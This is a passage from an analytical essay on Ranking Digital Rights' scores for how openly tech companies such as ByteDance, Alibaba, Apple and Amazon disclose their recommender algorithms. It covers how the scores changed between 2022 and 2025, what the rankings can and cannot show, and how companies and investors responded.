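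Scores fell mostly because RDR made its test harder. Every company except Google and AT&T improved on the questions that RDR had also asked in 2019. Facebook, for example, improved on them but still lost 11 points overall. The harder test only partly explains Google's fall, because Google also slipped on the old questions. A few companies gained enough elsewhere to raise their scores despite the new standards. VK, then called Mail.Ru, rose from 21% to 27% after it made explicit commitments to privacy and freedom of expression.

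The 2022 edition was the first chance to see whether companies had responded to the new standards, and Abrougui and colleagues' answer was "a resounding no". Yahoo scored highest on algorithmic transparency, at 22.45%.

Even that score came partly from a disclosure about advertising. Ranking Digital Rights' *Yahoo, Inc* (2022) notes that Yahoo was the only platform to state that human reviewers examined at least some of the advertising audiences its algorithms generated. The question about this review is one of the 11 entries in RDR's algorithmic transparency lens. If each entry counts equally, full credit on it would be worth about nine points and partial credit about four and a half. The question doesn't cover how Yahoo orders news or search results. Yahoo also got worse in other areas, failing to maintain its documentation on human rights impact assessments after a private equity firm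 bought it in 2021.

### The 2025 scores

In 2025 the average score on the lens was 21%. The table shows each company's lens score and overall score. Most of the figures come from Ranking Digital Rights, but those for ByteDance, Alibaba, Samsung and Tencent come from the website Altiorem's summary of the World Benchmarking Alliance edition. The ranges for Alphabet and Microsoft are inferred from the other companies' ranks.

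| Company | Algorithmic transparency, 2025 | Overall score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok) | 38% | 43% |
| Alibaba | 36% | 33% |
| Alphabet | Between 24% and 36% | 49% |
| Microsoft | Between 24% and 36% | 50% |
| Meta | 27% | 47% |
| Kakao | 23% | 44% |
| VK | 21% | 27% |
| X | 21% | 40% |
| Baidu | 19% | 33% |
| Yandex | 19% | 37% |
| Apple | 10% | 44% |
| Samsung | About 8% | 28% |
| Tencent | About 8% | 30% |
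| Amazon | 8% | 27% |

RDR ranked ByteDance and Alibaba in the first two places, Meta fourth and Kakao sixth. Alphabet and Microsoft must therefore have come third and fifth, in one order or the other.

Apple, Amazon, Samsung and Tencent scored lowest, but it is unclear which of them came last. The Altiorem summary gives all four 8%, but RDR's own figure for Apple is 10%. RDR also ranked Amazon 13th. If Amazon, Samsung and Tencent had all scored 8%, they would have tied for 12th, so either Samsung or Tencent probably scored slightly higher than Amazon.

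### Have scores risen?

The highest score in 2022 was Yahoo's 22.45%. In 2025, six companies scored higher on the same indicators. One of them, ByteDance, was new to the ranking, but the other five (Alibaba, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Kakao) must have improved on their 2022 scores.

Some of these rises are better evidence of change than others. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) re-evaluated a few of the 2022 answers under refined criteria, and a single answer can be worth several points on the lens. Kakao's 23% is so close to Yahoo's old score that one such correction could account for Kakao's minimum gain. Alibaba gained at least 13 points, which RDR attributed to new descriptions of its algorithms. Meta gained at least four points and had also published more about ranking on Facebook and Instagram.

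Replacing Yahoo with ByteDance alone raised the average by about one point. Ranking Digital Rights said it dropped Yahoo because the company's private equity ownership did not fit the World Benchmarking Alliance's selection criteria. ByteDance entered with the highest lens score. The other 13 companies averaged roughly 20%, not far below the best single score of 2022. Companies therefore did make progress on algorithms, but it was uneven and started from a very low level.

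Overall scores changed less, averaging about 38% across the 14 companies in both 2022 and 2025. Ten of the 13 companies that appeared in both editions improved, though often by only a point or so, and X's decline offset much of the gain. X's published total fell 16 points, from 56% to 40%. After correcting for the re-evaluated answers, RDR put the drop at 14.62 points, still the largest in the history of the index. X had stopped disclosing how it oversaw human rights issues and published no transparency reports in 2022 or 2023. VK's overall score also fell, by about two points, although it explained its algorithms more clearly than before.

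### Why Amazon and Apple lagged

Being an online retailer doesn't fully explain Amazon's low score. Alibaba runs the same kind of business, and RDR evaluated an online store and a voice assistant from each company, but Alibaba scored more than four times as high on the lens.

In its 2022 scorecard for Amazon, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found no policy on how the company developed or used algorithms. Amazon also did not disclose whether it used algorithms to find content that broke its store's rules. The company had announced its first human rights impact assessment, which covered the raw and recovered materials in its devices but not privacy, expression or discrimination. Abrougui and colleagues could not explain the neglect, but they ruled out a lack of resources, since Amazon had just reported record profits and $31.2 billion in annual advertising revenue. By 2025, Amazon's overall score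 had risen by little more than a point in RDR's corrected comparison.

Apple, by contrast, tied for fourth overall and had the best privacy score of any company. It scored 75% on security and 72% on how it handles government demands, the second-highest result on both. A company can score well on both without explaining how it recommends anything. Ranking Digital Rights found no general Apple policy on developing or using algorithms, and no commitment to human rights in that work. Apple disclosed that some of its privacy assessments included algorithmic systems, but gave no details.

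The services RDR evaluated may also have lowered Apple's score. They were iOS, iMessage, iCloud and Siri, and messaging and photo storage don't obviously need a recommender system. RDR leaves out questions that do not apply to a service, but Apple had not made clear whether it ranked or recommended content at all, though doing so would be easy.

Ranking Digital Rights gave ByteDance 11% on governance, ahead of only X, but the highest score of any company on freedom of expression, partly because TikTok explained its recommender system better than any other company did. Alibaba came second on algorithms but scored only 16% on government demands.

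### Small gaps and single answers

ByteDance's lead also depends on which services RDR compared. Apart from some governance questions about the parent company, ByteDance's score covers only TikTok, while Alphabet's is an average across YouTube, Search, Gmail and other services. ByteDance ranked above Alphabet on freedom of expression as a whole, even though TikTok itself ranked below YouTube. Averaging can lower the score of a company that explains one popular feed well but explains nothing about its email service.

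The scores also depend on the weights. Under equal weighting, moving from no credit to partial credit on one element of F12, the indicator for recommender systems, adds 50 ÷ 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.9 points, if all of a company's services improve equally. The two-point gap between Apple and Amazon could therefore reflect partial credit on just two or three elements. But a full mark for committing to human rights in the use of algorithms adds about nine points, so that commitment could account for nearly all of Samsung's score.

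The lens scores are more useful as broad bands than as an exact ranking. TikTok's 38% and Amazon's 8% reflect a large difference in what the companies had published. The order of Kakao, VK, X, Baidu and Yandex, which all scored between 19% and 23%, means very little.

### What silence proves

A low score is evidence that a company has not told the public something. Biddle and Zhang went further in their essay on the 2020 results. They conceded that companies might follow strong rules "behind closed doors", but argued that the lack of public explanation "indicates that companies do not have oversight" of their own systems.

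Low disclosure doesn't prove that a company has poor internal controls, because it may keep good ones quiet to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. The essay itself cites a 2016 study in which Facebook's own researchers measured how often its recommendations led people to extremist groups. Facebook was studying the system regardless of what it told users, and the problem was how it responded to the findings.

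Biddle and Zhang's better evidence comes from cases where Facebook's systems failed. In October 2020, soldiers shot Nigerians who were protesting against a police unit known as SARS. Instagram began labelling posts with the hashtag #EndSARS as false and showing them to fewer people. A Facebook employee later explained that the company's systems had confused the hashtag with misinformation about the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. When The Markup found that Facebook was still recommending political groups, staff said they were investigating why. These cases suggest that Facebook had weak control over its systems, but they concern only one company, and they would be equally strong evidence if Facebook had published an excellent policy.

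A high score does not mean that a policy works. ByteDance and Alibaba have the two highest scores on the lens. ByteDance's TikTok bans political advertising, but shortly before the 2024 US election, reports emerged of political content on the app that someone may have paid for. In Alibaba's scorecard, Ranking Digital Rights noted that South Korea had fined AliExpress for mishandling user information, despite the company's stated privacy commitments.

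### The case for scoring disclosure

RDR argues in its defence that outsiders need to understand how a company operates before they can push it to change. Abrougui and colleagues wrote that RDR's research helps others hold companies accountable for what they say they do, as well as for what RDR thinks they ought to do. The Markup's investigation is an example of holding a company to what it says, since it could show that Facebook had broken a promise only because Mark Zuckerberg had made that promise publicly.

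Testing the products directly would answer more questions, but companies may try to stop it. In October 2020, shortly before the US election, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the leaders of New York University's Ad Observatory, a project that collected data on how advertisers targeted people on Facebook. RDR doesn't need a company's permission to read its help pages, and it can apply the same questions to all 43 services. Full disclosure would also have limits. Vladan Joler, an artist and researcher who maps Facebook's algorithms, told Biddle and Zhang that even if the company released all its mathematical functions, their influence on society would be "really hard to understand".

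Abrougui and colleagues reported that companies cite their competitive position as a reason for withholding information. After RDR's first index in 2015, a contributor to an LSE blog pointed out that the law may also forbid a company to reveal information such as particular government warrants. Such a ban would excuse gaps in a report on government demands, but it hardly justifies not telling people whether a feed is in date order.

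Most published criticism of digital rights rankings is about rankings other than RDR's. Lokot and Wijermars (2023), in *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, compared seven rankings, including RDR's. The objections they cite about unsound methods and ideological bias mainly concern Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders, which grade countries. They found that RDR published its data and methods for every edition and documented the changes. They also listed corporations among RDR's funders, whereas RDR states that it takes no corporate money.

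Some of Lokot and Wijermars's general points about rankings apply to RDR. A ranking helps define what it measures, as RDR does when it treats opt-in as the right default for a recommender system. They also note that the less a ranking changes, the more its publisher depends on the accompanying story to attract attention. RDR's overstated 2025 headline that there was "no opting out" of companies' use of personal data fits that description.

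Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, examined 13 reports from ten technology companies. They warned that when companies' voluntary reports have no common format, companies can choose information that flatters them. They also warned of "transparency-washing", where reports focus on procedure and distract from whether anyone is accountable. RDR's fixed questions partly address the first problem, because a company loses points if it skips awkward ones. But RDR also gives much of its credit for procedure, so a company could earn points for the kind of statement that worries Urman and Makhortykh.

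### How companies replied

In 2022 Google and the three Chinese companies were the only platforms that gave no feedback on their preliminary results. Because feedback can raise a score, some of the difference between companies' scores may reflect how much effort they put into answering RDR.

Only some companies have replied to the published results. By 20 July 2021, two months after Access Now first wrote to companies about the 2020 index, 11 had responded publicly. In 2022 VK referred to its existing sustainability reporting, and Kakao described its new committee and its human rights team, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on 14 Big Tech companies*. After the 2025 edition, only Meta and Microsoft had answered Access Now by 20 October.

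Meta was the only company to challenge Ranking Digital Rights' (RDR) standards in 2022, arguing that at least some of the goals should be attainable. RDR replied that all of them were. In 2015, for example, no ranked company published data on the content it removed under its own rules, but by 2022 companies that didn't were becoming the exception. Meta's argument was stronger for algorithms, where no platform had earned even a quarter of the available points. But at least part of that standard was attainable, since Telefónica and Vodafone had already committed to human rights in developing and using algorithms by the 2020 index.

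Meta also questioned why private messaging services should meet the same criteria as social media. RDR answered that Messenger was not yet encrypted by default, and that even WhatsApp could explain its automated filtering and account restrictions. This answer is fair for rules about blocking accounts but less convincing for recommendations, which matter far more on Instagram than in a private chat.

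### Have the scores changed what companies do?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) says its index has contributed to better disclosure since 2015 in areas such as content removals, account restrictions and the security of user information. Algorithms are not among the areas it lists, but RDR published the list with the 2020 method, before the new standards could have had much effect. RDR's influence is also hard to separate from other causes. For example, RDR attributes Alibaba's improvement largely to China's regulatory crackdown and pressure from international investors.

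The clearest way the scores might influence companies is through investors. In 2021, investors with nearly $6 trillion in assets signed a statement challenging companies to make specific improvements that RDR had identified. By the following spring, the signatories' combined assets had reached $9 trillion. Shareholders also cited RDR's standards in resolutions at Apple and Twitter during the 2022 annual meeting season.

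Apple published its first App Store Transparency Report in 2023, after an agreement with a coalition of shareholders. The report covers the apps Apple rejected or removed, including at governments' request, but not how the App Store ranks apps. Its publication is the best example of investors obtaining something RDR had asked for, although it doesn't prove that RDR's scores were decisive.

In 2022, RDR directly supported shareholder resolutions asking Alphabet and Meta to assess how their targeted advertising affects human rights. At both companies, special shares give insiders extra votes, so the leadership can defeat a proposal that most other shareholders support. By 2025, Alphabet was the only one of the 14 platforms to disclose any such assessment, a civil rights audit that covered content moderation on its advertising platforms. Meta had become less open on the subject since 2022.
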